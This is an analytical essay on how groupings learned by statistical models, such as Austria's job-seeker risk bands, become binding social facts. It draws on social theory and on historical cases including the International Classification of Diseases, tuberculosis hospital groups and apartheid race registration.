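# How categories learned by models become binding social facts

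## What a learned category is, and when a category becomes binding

A learned category is a group of people or cases whose boundary comes from fitting a statistical model to data rather than from a definition written beforehand. Patient subtypes in medicine, risk bands in lending and customer segments in retail can all arise this way. Many such groups are never used outside the analysis that produced them. Others come to have consequences for people, whether or not the groups matched anything real at the start. Hardening is the process by which a pattern in data becomes a fact people have to deal with.

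A hypothetical 53-year-old woman in Vienna has lost her job in a shop, has back trouble, and registers with Austria's public employment service. The service's model would match her with former clients who shared her age band, health, schooling, work history and several other characteristics, and treat the share of them who found work as her own chance. If that chance of six months' unsubsidised work in the next two years is below 25%, she belongs to the "low" group. According to *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025), the service planned to send this group to cheaper outside counselling, and keep its own intensive counselling and most of its costly training and job subsidies for people in the middle group. At 26% she would be in the middle group, and *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) points out that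 a single percentage point could decide a person's group. The service meant to start using the system in 2020, but in January 2025 a dispute with the data protection authority was still preventing it.

Caseworkers in Vienna could tell without a model that some clients had poor prospects. The model added a numerical cutoff and a rule for placing each client above or below it.

### Three ways a model produces groups

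Clustering groups cases by similarity alone, with no correct answers to learn from. A retailer might describe each customer by spending, visit frequency and distance from the shop, and let an algorithm group customers with similar figures. In k-means, a common procedure, each cluster has a centroid (the average of its members), and a new customer joins the cluster whose centroid is nearest. The analyst still chooses which characteristics to use, how to measure similarity and usually how many clusters to create.

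Those decisions matter because statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster. Hennig (2015) observes in *What are the true clusters?* that most papers proposing a new clustering method never define the "true clusters" the method should find. He distinguishes two aims. A researcher with a "realist" aim wants to discover a structure that exists apart from the analysis, as a biologist does when delimiting species. A researcher with a "constructive" aim wants a workable division, whether or not it reflects an essential difference. The retailer who needs five mailing lists has a constructive aim, so he can hardly be wrong about how many kinds of customer really exist, though he can still be wrong about what sells.

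Even when the aim is to find real categories, the data alone cannot determine which clustering is right. A species may be spread over a wide area and vary greatly in size, so k-means, which penalises large distances within a cluster, is poorly suited to identifying it. A real division may also leave no trace in a given dataset. Hennig gives the example of an attitude survey in which men and women answer much alike.

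Latent class analysis instead assumes that a population contains hidden groups, and that membership in them explains why certain answers go together. If diabetes and high blood pressure often occur in the same people, the model might account for this with one class in which both are common and another in which both are rare. Within each class, knowing whether someone has one illness gives no further information about whether they have the other. Researchers usually fit a model with one class, then two, then three, and compare how well each fits.

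Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, call the choice of how many classes to use critical but subjective, and say that in practice there is no one true model. They also stress that class membership is probabilistic. In their example, a person has a 10% chance of belonging to one class, an 8% chance of belonging to another and an 82% chance of belonging to the last. If an institution records only the 82% class, its file omits the 18% chance that the person belongs elsewhere.

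*Chronic Disease Patterns and Their Relationship With Health-Related Quality of Life*, a study of older South Koreans, shows the usual sequence. The researchers fitted models with one to five classes to survey data on chronic illness. They chose three classes based on the fit statistics, how distinct and interpretable the classes looked, and how many people each held. They then named the classes, calling one the "relatively healthy group". The researchers' judgment therefore helped shape the model's grouping and supplied the names, and a doctor or an official would later read names like these.

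Banding is the simplest of the three methods and, in public administration, perhaps the most consequential. A model predicts an outcome for each person as a number, and somebody divides the range of numbers into bands. *Development of an emergency department triage tool to predict admission or discharge* describes a hospital tool that estimates each older patient's probability of admission. Its developers first set the cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.5, which put 18.9% of patients in the low band, 73.2% in the moderate band and 7.9% in the high band. They then tried cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.4. A patient with a probability of 0.45 moves from moderate to high risk under the second scheme, although neither the patient nor the prediction has changed.

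The cut-offs in a single system can have more than one rationale. According to their first document, the Austrian developers chose the thresholds to make the model as good as possible at identifying both those who would find work and those who would not. The employment service later told the equal-treatment ombud that it had placed the thresholds so that errors would concentrate in the middle group, where a mistake harms the job seeker least. Allhutter and colleagues record both accounts and note the contradiction. Both reasons are defensible, and neither depends on a natural gap in employability at 25%.

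Clustering and latent class analysis discover groups only in the sense that nobody specified them before the analysis. Banding assigns people to predefined groups (low, medium, high) and learns only which group each person belongs in. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between unsupervised learning, which forms its own clusters, and supervised learning, which uses examples already labeled with the right answer. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) treat both as ways of classifying people at scale, much as bureaucracies did with paper files.

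Discovery and assignment are harder to separate in practice, because a grouping discovered once can be used to assign people for years. A clinic that places a patient in a subtype discovered by an old cluster analysis is assigning. The distinction still helps to identify what has gone wrong. A discovered grouping can fail because the groups do not exist, while the more likely faults in an assigned one are a poor prediction, a badly placed cut-off or a mistake about the individual.

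### What makes a fact social

None of these methods makes a group binding on its members. A group becomes binding only through what people and institutions do with it, which two accounts of social reality help explain.

The older definition is from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, whose 1895 chapter *What is a Social Fact?* (translated by W. D. Halls in 1982) describes a social fact as a way of acting "capable of exerting over the individual an external constraint". The constraint is external because it exists apart from any one person's mind and was usually there before that person arrived. Durkheim gives the example of language. No law forces a Frenchman to speak French to his neighbours, but in practice he cannot do otherwise. The constraint is easy to miss until someone resists it, for example by trying to pay a shopkeeper in a currency the shopkeeper will not take. Durkheim also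 held that social facts come in degrees of "crystallisation", from a passing mood in a crowd to a written legal code.

The American philosopher John Searle asked how such facts come to exist. The central formula in Searle (2006), *Social Ontology*, is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). The paper is money because people collectively accept it as money, not because of its chemistry, but a person who thinks a twenty is a fifty is still mistaken. The status carries what Searle calls deontic powers, meaning rights, duties, permissions and requirements. The formula also fits the Viennese job seeker. A person with a predicted chance below 25% counts as a low-prospects client at the employment service and has different entitlements as a result.

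Searle reserves the term "institutional fact" for cases like money, and uses "social fact" for anything that involves shared intentions, including a wolf pack hunting together. This report uses "social fact" in a narrower sense that draws partly on Searle. A social fact is something that exists because people and institutions treat it as existing, and that constrains individuals who do not agree with it.

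Acceptance can begin without a rule. In a later essay, *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle imagines a group that falls into the habit of deciding nothing until Sally has arrived. The group has made Sally its boss without any procedure for appointing one. Learned categories can probably gain authority in the same way, when staff get into the habit of waiting for the score before they decide. A category can also bind people who haven't accepted it. The office's acceptance is enough to close the training course to the job seeker, even if she has never heard of the low group.

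### A test for binding categories

A category is binding to the degree that it meets four conditions:

1. Consequences: membership changes what a person receives, owes or may do.
2. Reliance: bodies that did not make the category act on it.
3. No easy exit: members cannot readily leave the category or contest their place in it.
4. Persistence: the category stays in use after its original evidence has disappeared or turned out to be wrong.

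The test is this reference's own. Durkheim and Searle supply much of the thinking behind it, but neither proposed it.

The plainest condition is that a category has consequences, and the Austrian plan would have met it on the first day of use. Reliance takes longer to develop. Searle stresses that institutional facts interlock. For example, his salary counts as money at his bank, and that money counts towards his taxes and his credit card bill. A risk band is easy to abandon when one office uses it only for its own planning, but once an insurer, a ministry and a software supplier have built their own procedures on it, its maker can no longer withdraw it alone.

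Whether a person can leave a category depends partly on the rules. In the Austrian design, an offer from an employer moved a client into the high group, and clients under 25 whom the model scored as low went into the middle group. The 53-year-old would have had to rely on her caseworker, who kept the final decision and was supposed to treat the score as a "second opinion". How much that helps depends on how often caseworkers depart from the score in practice.

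Exit also depends on knowing that the classification exists. People can change a classification by responding to it (the looping effect), but Farrell and Fourcade argue that they can respond knowingly only if they are aware of it. In their example of American credit, anyone who looked at a map could see redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black. When a credit score draws on signals as faint as a phone's average battery level, a refused borrower has little to object to and cannot easily identify others in the same position.

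boyd (2023), in *The Structuring Work of Algorithms*, adds a legal difficulty. American anti-discrimination law starts from named classes such as race, religion and sex, and a model can sort people to their disadvantage along lines that match none of them. This is a danger she foresees and not a count of cases. It does suggest, though, that a discovered category may be harder to fight than a traditional one for the plain reason that it has no public name.

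Persistence most closely resembles Searle's parable of the wall. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps people out because it is high and solid. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step across, but it still keeps people out because they treat it as a boundary they must not cross. A learned category can likewise remain in use in forms and budgets after the data that justified it have become outdated or a later study has failed to find the groups.

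This condition needs more care than the others. It can be observed only after someone has seriously challenged the evidence, so we don't know whether it holds for many recent systems. It may also be reasonable for a category to survive the challenge, if somebody has meanwhile found a better justification for it.

No single condition is enough to make a category binding, and the conditions do not add up to a score. Star signs have remained in use for centuries after any evidence for them was gone, but they bind hardly anyone, because being a Capricorn has almost no consequences. Blood groups have grave consequences in surgery, every hospital relies on them, and nobody can leave one. People would presumably stop using them if they were refuted, and there is no reason to want them to be less binding. The test measures how strongly a category binds people, and whether that is bad is a separate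 question.

### Useful, true and binding

A learned category can work, be real, or be something we are stuck with, and any of these can be true without the others. Arguments about learned categories often go wrong because the three sound like degrees of the same property.

A category is true of the world if its boundary marks a difference that would exist even if nobody had drawn the line. One sign of such a difference is a zone of rarity, the psychiatric term for a range between two groups where few cases fall. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, found little evidence that natural boundaries separate most recognised mental disorders from each other or from normality. A diagnosis without such a boundary may still help a doctor choose a treatment, which is why they wanted to keep validity and utility separate.

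A band of scores can hardly be true in this sense, since nobody supposes that employability has a gap at 25%. The nearest equivalent is accuracy. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of the Austrian model, found that it would misclassify more than 30% of job seekers.

Whether a category is useful depends on what it is used for. The Austrian employment service wanted to move money from the low group to the middle one because it believed programmes did less for people with poor prospects. Eppel and colleagues tested this belief with records from 2014 to 2017, before profiling could have influenced who got help. They rebuilt the model, sorted the unemployed of those years into its three groups, and compared people who entered a programme with similar people who did not, following both for five years. Wage subsidies and publicly created jobs helped the low group more than the middle one.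 Training did not consistently help the middle group more either, although moving some externally provided courses there might have brought a small gain.

The paper's version of the model is approximate, using cut-offs of 55% and 30% instead of 66% and 25%, and this kind of matching cannot rule out differences that the records miss. Still, the result exposes a gap in the plan's reasoning that better prediction would not close, because a model can correctly predict who will struggle to find work without identifying who would benefit from help. The paper also cites an evaluation from Kentucky with a similar result, in which unemployment claimants with higher risk scores did not systematically gain more from compulsory job services.

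Whether a category is binding is a separate question from whether it marks a real difference or is useful. The difference between left- and right-handed people is real and useful to a maker of scissors, but in most places today it binds nobody. A school's cut-off date for admission is binding, though it corresponds to no difference between two children born a day apart. They may start school a year apart, and their parents mostly cannot argue the date away. The date is at least convenient for the school. Searle's line of stones might be binding without being useful at all, if the villagers still walked the long way round after the enemy who prompted the wall had long since gone.

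## Theories of how a classification changes what it classifies

Searle's wall began as a physical barrier, but a learned category usually begins as a column in an analyst's spreadsheet, and much has to happen before it binds anyone. Philosophers, historians of information systems and sociologists of markets have each described part of that process. Most of them studied cases without machine learning, so their accounts need some adapting.

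### People who respond to their label

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking began studying in 1983 how classifications of people affect the people in them. *Making Up People*, his essay for the London Review of Books, describes what he calls the looping effect. When experts describe a kind of person, some of the people described hear about it and begin to act and think of themselves differently. The description then fits them less well, so the experts revise it, and more people hear the revised version.

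Ian Hacking's main example is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, at first in patients with two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and drawing out more personalities had become part of the therapy.

Hacking distinguishes two claims about multiple personality. The first, that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, is contentious. The second, more modest claim is that by 1985 multiple personality had become a way to be a person, which it had not been in 1955. People had come to experience themselves, and to deal with their families and employers, as multiples. Believers and sceptics can both accept the modest claim, so Hacking doesn't need to decide whether the disorder was real. He thinks the modest claim also holds for high-functioning autism, although he finds it absurd to suppose that autism did not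 exist before it had a name. Looping can therefore happen to well-founded categories as well as doubtful ones.

Hacking's framework has five parts: the classification, the people in it, the institutions that use it, the knowledge about those people, and the experts who produce the knowledge. The institutions matter most for learned categories. In *Kinds of People* (2007), Hacking gives a plausible but undocumented reconstruction of how officials of the Persian empire sorted its subjects for tax and recruitment. Some of those peoples might not have existed as a kind until the empire had classified, organised and taxed them, and in time they would identify themselves by the official name for at least some purposes.

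Hacking's account predicts very little about a learned category while the groups stay in the analyst's file. Once an institution uses the label and the people it describes hear of it, they should drift away from the profile the model learned, and the next model should find a different group. The theory is hard to refute because Hacking does not say which way they will drift, and people may grow into a label or rebel against it.

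Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that Hacking conflates changes in the people classified with changes in the classification itself. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but it seldom forces psychiatrists to revise what depression means, because that would require many patients to change in the same way. Tsou accepts that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality, but thinks it is much rarer than Hacking suggests, and expects categories with a biological basis, such as breast cancer, to remain stable. The distinction is also useful for learned categories. A shopper who discovers that a retailer has classified her as a "bargain hunter" and starts shopping elsewhere has reacted to a label, but there is no loop until enough others do the same to change the retailer's next clustering.

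### Categories that vanish into the paperwork

A classification can also become binding without anyone thinking about it. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) treats classifications as infrastructure that is built into forms, software and contracts and noticed mainly when something breaks. An ideal classification would apply consistent principles, put every case in exactly one category and leave nothing out, but Bowker and Star have never found a working system that does all this. Somebody always has to decide where the awkward cases go, and once the system runs smoothly, people stop noticing those decisions. Bowker and Star write that the decisions behind the many standards drawn up by nineteenth-century agencies, manufacturers and animal breeders are "forever lost to the historical record".

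Standards are also expensive to change, and nothing ensures that the best one wins. Bowker and Star mention the stock example of VHS videotape, which beat an arguably better rival. A category is even harder to change when it serves as what they call a boundary object, something that several communities share but each adapts to its own work. A diagnosis, for example, may be a clinical finding to a doctor and a billing code to the accounts department. They cite Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the terms of their diagnostic manual to communicate with colleagues and accountants, though many don't believe in the categories. If Young is right, a category can stay in use even when hardly any of its users believe in it.

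This account predicts that a learned category will last longest where other people's systems take it as an input, and that how well it first fit the data will have little effect on its survival. The evidence has a selection problem, because Bowker and Star's main cases, including the international list of diseases and apartheid's racial categories, were large enough to leave archives. A customer segment that a company dropped after a year leaves almost no record, so we cannot learn from their book how often categories fail to take hold.

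### Models that help to make themselves true

The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance performative when saying it is itself an act. A groom who says "I do", for example, is taking part in a marriage, not reporting on one. *Is Economics Performative?*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), applies the idea to the theory of options, which are contracts that give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. To call economics performative is to claim that it affects markets as well as describing them.

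MacKenzie distinguishes several grades of performativity. The weakest requires only that people use a model, the next that their use has some effect, and the strongest that it makes the world more like the model. In the reverse case, counterperformativity, using the model makes the world less like it.

Healy (2006) points out in *MacKenzie's Engine* that the weakest grade is nearly trivial. An options exchange consists of people acting on their ideas, so of course ideas about options are part of it, whereas Halley's Comet would carry on without us. The interesting cases lie between this grade and the opposite extreme, the claim that any formula would have come true if sufficiently important people had proposed it, which MacKenzie himself calls crude.

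An invented example shows why the grades matter for learned categories. A model puts 1,000 unemployed people in a low band and forecasts that 200 of them will find work. If nothing changed, 300 would. But the employment office shortens their appointments because they are in the low band, and only 210 find work. The forecast looks accurate because the office helped bring it about. If the office had instead given them its best caseworkers and 400 had found work, the forecast would have looked badly wrong. An office that judged the model by its accuracy alone would keep it in the first case and scrap it in the second.

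Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, complains that the theory cannot be proved wrong, because its defenders call it performativity when a model's predictions come true and counterperformativity when they fail. MacKenzie and Bamford (2018), in *Counterperformativity*, partly answer this objection by reserving the term for cases in which using the model actively undermines the model's own assumptions, which excludes ordinary failure. But distinguishing counterperformativity from ordinary failure requires knowing what would have happened without the model. In the example, that is the figure of 300, which a real office usually has no way of knowing.

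The philosopher Uskali Mäki raises a different objection in *Performativity*. He argues that the term "performativity" blurs the difference between making something so by definition and causing it. In the Austrian case, the office's cut-off would make the job seeker a low-group client by definition. Being in that group may also make her less likely to find work, but that is a causal claim that has to be tested against evidence.

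### Scores that become kinds of people, and back again

In *Categories All the Way Down* (2017), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy describe a cycle in which institutions cut a continuous score into ranks, people come to treat the ranks as kinds of person with different worth, and the kinds then serve as raw material for the next score. For example, a customer's credit score commonly depends in part on how much of her credit limit she has used. If her bank lowers the limit, her score falls, though she has done nothing. If this happens enough, she becomes a "subprime" borrower, to whom firms sell expensive loans as products suited to her needs. Fourcade and Healy call a person's position in such a scheme a "classification situation" because it affects the prices and opportunities available to her. They also borrow a colleague's phrase, "off-label" use, for the use of a score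 for a purpose its makers did not design it for.

Their best example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*, a magazine that relatively few people read. The ranking uses test scores, spending and a survey of reputation, among other things. The method is poor, and the reputation survey feeds the existing hierarchy back into the result. Applicants and deans still treat the ranking as an objective fact and base decisions on it. Harvard Law School could announce in 2017 that it would accept a different admissions test because its standing did not depend on the magazine. Most schools lack that freedom. Those with more status outside a category may therefore find it easier to leave.

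Law schools, however, know their rank and can see roughly how the magazine arrives at it. Fourcade and Healy predicted that machine learning would produce still firmer social facts, because hardly anyone would be able to trace how the groups arose. One could argue the opposite, since it is hard for people to organise their lives around a rank they have never seen.

In *Loops, ladders and links*, Fourcade and Johns (2020) extend the cycle to clustering. Like ranking, clustering begins with a scale, in this case the measured distance between cases, and then cuts it somewhere. They argue that social media users who behave consistently are easier to match with an audience, which gives people a reason to "play to type". Their evidence is mostly examples, including a remark from one heavy user, which make the mechanism believable but don't show how strong it is.

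### Human choices in "unsupervised" learning

All of these accounts start once somebody has a classification to use. *Unsupervised by any other name* (Bechmann and Bowker, 2019) examines how the classification is made. In one of two demonstrations on Facebook data, Bechmann and Bowker used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to find out what people's news feeds were about. The learning was unsupervised because nobody gave the program a list of topics.

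People nevertheless made decisions at every stage. The data excluded anyone not on Facebook. Bechmann and Bowker say the possible choices include translating everything into one language, which loses nuances, and removing users who share unusually much or little. The researchers set the number of topics in advance. They cleaned the text with an idea of what a meaningful cluster would look like, then interpreted the clusters by hand under broader headings. Researchers can also change an earlier choice if a result is unsatisfactory. Bechmann and Bowker conclude that the seemingly unsupervised model had become "extremely supervised".

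The demonstration is meant as an illustration, and it cannot show how different the topics would have been under other choices. But it does show that someone is responsible for a discovered group.

### From a spreadsheet to a social fact

Together, these writers' theories suggest a series of steps by which a learned category could become a binding social fact. For example, a health insurer might be deciding which of its members with diabetes its nurses should call.

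1. Choose variables. An analyst uses missed appointments and pharmacy records, because the insurer already has them. Bechmann and Bowker describe this kind of choice.
2. Group. The analyst asks for four clusters, since four fit on a slide. This too is in Bechmann and Bowker, and Fourcade and Johns add that any such grouping cuts a scale.
3. Name. One cluster becomes the "low engagers". Bechmann and Bowker show the naming, and Hacking explains its importance: a name gives people something to respond to.
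4. Record. The name becomes a field in each member's file, and so part of Bowker and Star's infrastructure.
5. Attach consequences. Nurses stop calling low engagers, who seldom pick up. The members are now in a classification situation (Fourcade and Healy), and the use of the model has effects (MacKenzie).
6. Reuse elsewhere. A chain of clinics obtains the field and uses it to allocate appointments. Bowker and Star's boundary objects and Fourcade and Healy's off-label use both cover this.
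7. Forget the origin. The analyst leaves, and new staff take low engagement for a trait that some patients have. Bowker and Star describe how the decisions disappear, and Fourcade and Healy how the result comes to look natural.
8. Adapt. Without calls, members miss more appointments. Some who learn of the label protest, and others give up. Hacking accounts for those who know, and MacKenzie for changes that the treatment itself brings about.
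9. Retrain. A new model learns from years in which nobody called the low engagers, and finds the same cluster, sharper than before. This is MacKenzie's strongest grade, and also Fourcade and Healy's return from kinds of people to scores.

None of these authors sets out the whole sequence, and a category may not complete it. Most customer segments, for example, are presumably dropped after the presentation that introduced them. The order can also vary, since members may start to adapt to a label long before anyone forgets where it came from.

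Retraining is not essential either. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue in *Technohybridism* that machine-generated language can circulate and have social consequences even if nobody trains another model on it, and the same applies to classifications of people. The insurer's category has consequences once the nurses stop calling, and other organizations rely on it once the clinics use it. If the evidence behind the category is then forgotten, the category is more likely to persist, because staff who do not know what the evidence was cannot notice that it has gone.

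### The case for fluid categories

Several writers describe machine-made categories that seem too unstable to change the people they classify. Cheney-Lippold (2016), in *Jus Algoritmi*, studied documents about the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The agency had to respect the privacy rights of American citizens, but an internet address does not show a user's citizenship. It therefore treated a user as foreign if signals such as telephone numbers, internet addresses and language indicated this with at least 51% confidence. Every new email or search could change that figure. On Cheney-Lippold's reading, somebody in Michigan could become a foreigner, and later a citizen again, without travelling. Users could not deliberately practise this kind of citizenship or identify with it, and until the leak they did not know it existed.

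Patients with multiple personality knew their diagnosis, watched talk shows about it and met one another. Hacking had once written that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, but in 1991 he visited one. People classified as 51% foreign, by contrast, will not gather in this way.

Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", according to Farrell and Fourcade, and each film a viewer chooses can shift her place among them. In the older kind of loop between categories and the people they describe, people knowingly accepted, disputed or subverted their classification. Farrell and Fourcade think much of this has given way to closed loops, in which software assigns people to categories without their knowledge, records their reactions and assigns them again. Fourcade and Johns retell a story from Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy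 Cambridge Analytica, who searched consumer data for donors to anti-gay churches who also shopped at organic food stores, and found a handful. A campaign could now aim messages at them, but they had no organisation, no name for themselves and probably no idea that they had anything in common.

On this view, looping should be weak. Most members have never heard of their label, and scattered individuals are unlikely to change in the same way, which Tsou's stricter definition requires. Stereotypes also have no time to form about a group that the software redraws every week. Constant recomputation might even help the people classified, because a mistaken placement can disappear at the next update, whereas a diagnosis in a paper file may follow a patient for life.

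Most of this seems right about looping, but it is much less damaging to the idea of hardening. A person's place in a category can change while the category and its consequences stay fixed. In the surveillance case, a user's status could change from day to day, but the 51% rule did not, and anyone on the wrong side of it still lost legal protection. The agency also aimed to store what it collected for an undetermined period, so someone who counted as a citizen again on Tuesday might still have had Monday's messages in the files.

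A classification can also change people who don't know about it. Hacking mentions a rival view that people are changed by how they are treated, not by ideas. Even if ideas change people too, a job seeker who never learns of being put in the low group still goes without the training course, and two years later has fewer skills to offer.

Frequent updates may change little. Fourcade and Johns argue that a system which learns from accumulated data gives a new fact little weight against many old ones. They point to victims of identity theft, who struggle to repair a bad online reputation even after the truth is known. Another organisation may also hold a copy of the label that nobody updates. The clinics that copied the insurer's field in March still list the same patients as low engagers in November.

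So an institution can keep a label fixed for people who never learn of it. Neither side has counted how often institutions do this. Cheney-Lippold worked from leaked documents and legal texts rather than the histories of individual users, and the reply rests largely on what organisations are able to do.

### What would tell the two views apart

People whom an updated model has moved from one group to another provide the best test of whether categories are as fluid as Cheney-Lippold suggests or whether institutions hold labels fixed. If categories are that fluid, these people's treatment should change soon after their score, and the old label should no longer affect what they are offered. If institutions hold labels fixed, the old label should remain in case files, contracts and other organisations' copies after the score changes. People whose scores never changed can't help distinguish the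 two views, because both predict the same treatment for them.

The adjusted Rand index can also compare whole groupings of the same people. It is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. Suppose the insurer's clusterings from successive years score close to 0. The fluid view is right about that insurer if its nurses change whom they call each year. But if there is a "low engagers" budget every year, with the same rules, the category has hardened even though most of the people in it change.

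Researchers could test whether awareness matters by comparing people who know their label with similar people who don't. If Hacking's mechanism is at work, the change should occur mainly among those who know. If both groups change alike, the cause is probably how others treat them because of the label. If neither group changes but neither can leave the category, the category is binding without a looping effect.

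Any such study needs a baseline, since a group can change for reasons unrelated to its label, such as a recession. Liapis and Panagopoulos ask for the same precaution in studying language, where some changes would have happened without the machines. The cleanest comparison would be with offices where the model runs but the staff never see its output. If people in the low band do just as badly there, the label did not cause their poor results.

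## Disease and census categories: what the historical studies found

Historians of classification rarely have a comparison case, such as a second office where the same system ran but nobody saw its output. They usually have one country, one category and whatever records survive. But they can follow a category for decades, and most learned categories are too new for that. None of the four categories described here came from fitting a model to data. A committee of statisticians drew up the first, a parliament enacted the second, and officials, campaigners and television executives together settled the third. The fourth came from a rule for coding census forms.

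### The International Classification of Diseases

In 1891 the International Statistical Institute asked a committee to prepare a standard list of causes of death. Jacques Bertillon, who ran Paris's city statistical office, headed the committee and adapted the list his office already used. Agencies in Mexico, Canada and the United States began using it immediately. The League of Nations and then the World Health Organization later took over the list, now called the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and committees have revised it about every ten years.

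Bowker (1996), in *The History of Information Infrastructures*, connects the list with cholera. Pilgrims who caught the disease at Mecca used to die on the long journey home, on foot or by sailing ship. Railways and steamships brought them back to France still alive and infectious, so governments needed to know who was dying of what in other countries.

Administrative needs did much to shape the list. For a long time it had only 200 headings because the folio sheets that census offices used had room for only 200 lines. The 1938 edition had a separate heading for suicide on the railways, which Bowker attributes to the railway authorities' need to count the bodies. Electrocution in a mine and electrocution on a battlefield had different numbers because they concerned different government departments. Suicide on the railways was a separate kind of death only because somebody wanted the figure,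 but most headings named real diseases, such as cholera, that killed people whether or not anyone listed them.

Institutions began using the figures before the figures were reliable. A League of Nations plan of 1936 acknowledged that much of the data on illness was not comparable between countries, or even between two school doctors in the same town. The planners used the data anyway because, in their experience, data rarely became comparable until somebody demanded it. Demand grew, and governments passed laws requiring doctors to report causes of death and adopted a standard certificate for the purpose. Insurers used the list to set payments for treatment and estimate customers' risk, and epidemiologists used it to trace new diseases.

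All this made the list hard to change. The conference that prepared the 1938 edition gave up many improvements so that new figures would remain comparable with old ones and clerks could keep their habits. The Nordic countries put off adopting the ninth revision for several years because they thought the switch would cost more than it was worth.

Death certificates remained unreliable. Bowker and Star cite a 1927 manual on deaths with several causes, which listed some 8,300 terms. These could combine in 34 million ways, and full instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors, who mostly found the form boring, had favourite causes of death, and the findings of the few hospital autopsies often differed from what the doctors had written. Some rules also put the government's needs first. From 1932, a death to which cholera and leukaemia had contributed equally was counted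 as cholera, because cholera was the public health problem.

Families and doctors could keep an embarrassing cause of death out of the records. Syphilis, for example, might be recorded as heart failure on a certificate that relatives would read. In 1927 the Dutch government tried to prevent this by having the real cause sent anonymously to its statistical office, while the family received a more tactful version. Recorded deaths from syphilis and suicide in Amsterdam rose considerably, and those from vaguer causes such as peritonitis fell, probably because reporting had changed rather than the actual causes of death.

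A category can also limit what later researchers can find. When doctors identified AIDS in the 1980s, they could hardly search old mortality statistics for earlier cases. Clerks had recorded a single underlying cause for each death, so any early victims were counted under whichever infection had killed them.

### Tuberculosis patients and their timetables

For the ICD, a person either died of tuberculosis or did not. *Of Lungs and Lungers* (Star and Bowker, 1996), an article version of the tuberculosis chapter in their book, examines the finer categories applied to living patients. The American handbook on diagnosis divided cases into active and inactive. In 1955 its editors also allowed "probably active" and "probably inactive", but urged doctors to avoid both. In 1961 they needed a class for cases that were neither active nor inactive, so they brought back "quiescent", a term they had retired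 ten years earlier.

Tuberculosis hospitals had their own system of groups, which determined how patients lived. The sociologist Julius Roth, who was a tuberculosis patient while writing his doctoral thesis, compared several American hospitals in the late 1950s. Patients who moved up a group might be allowed two hours a day out of bed, or a shopping trip. Doctors considered the bacteria and the X-rays, but also how long someone had been there. They kept patients who seemed to recover quickly because, they said, "TB just isn't cured that fast". One woman told Roth that she had been in Group 1 since November, and that her husband looked at the tag and thought she would never be promoted.

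Star and Bowker use "torque" for the strain on a person's life when a classification conflicts with it. A patient's illness, her marriage and career, and the hospital's categories each move at their own pace. She may hardly notice the categories if the three roughly match, but a mismatch that lasts for years twists her life out of shape.

Much of the evidence for this comes from a novel, Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain*. In the article's best story, a woman has lived in a Swiss sanatorium for so long that she dreads being cured. She dips her thermometer in her tea to fake a fever, so the staff give her one without markings, which only a doctor with a measuring stick can read. The other patients call it the "silent sister". Mann knew such a place from visiting his wife, so the story may be true to life, but it can't show how often patients felt this way. The patients were also seriously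 ill and far from home, which would have strained their lives however they were classified.

### Race classification in South Africa

The National Party came to power in South Africa in 1948 and created a far more drastic classification. Its Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to place everyone in a racial group. The four main groups were European, Asiatic, "native" or Bantu, and coloured, the official term for people of mixed descent. The director of the census made the first assignments from the 1951 census returns.

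A person's registered group determined most of what they could do. Posel, Hyslop and Nieftagodien (2001), in *Debating 'race' in South African scholarship*, list other laws of the period that segregated residential areas and public facilities and prohibited sex across racial lines. Schools, employers, hospitals and the police also had to know people's race, and even ambulances were segregated. The laws were not always consistent. The child of an Indian father and an African mother could grow up in an Indian area, then be classified as African on an identity card at sixteen and have to leave home.

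The system bound millions of people for four decades, although no scientific evidence supported its four groups and lawyers said so at the time. Bowker and Star quote a 1960 legal review that concluded the legislature was "attempting to define the indefinable". In 1952 a doctor told a medico-legal society in Johannesburg that a policeman or tram conductor could judge a person's race with more conviction than a geneticist.

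At first the test was appearance and "general acceptance", not descent. Bowker and Star think this was because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black ancestry. A tribunal began by looking at the person. Someone who was obviously not white could go no further, and in doubtful cases the tribunal asked whether the community accepted the person as white. Employers, clergy and neighbours gave sworn statements. Officials felt earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones. People who had been through the process described the "pencil test", in which hair that held a pencil counted as too woolly for a coloured person. One observer estimated that an average investigation took about twelve minutes.

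Anyone who objected to their classification had thirty days to appeal, first to a local board and ultimately to the Supreme Court. The average wait was fourteen months. About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. By May 1956 officials had ruled on 18,469 people whose claimed group was in dispute, and had classified only 1,182 of them as white. The courts upheld the board in only one of the ten reported reclassification cases they decided on the merits, but that is a small sample, and most people could not afford to take a case that far.

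A child classified as coloured could not attend a white school while her family appealed, but if she went to a coloured school, the board could treat this as evidence that she was coloured. The classification thus produced some of the evidence that officials later used to confirm it. In one Cape Town family, classified as coloured in 1961, a daughter studied by correspondence for eight years to avoid this problem. The family won after a stranger read about them in a newspaper and lent them R500 for the appeal.

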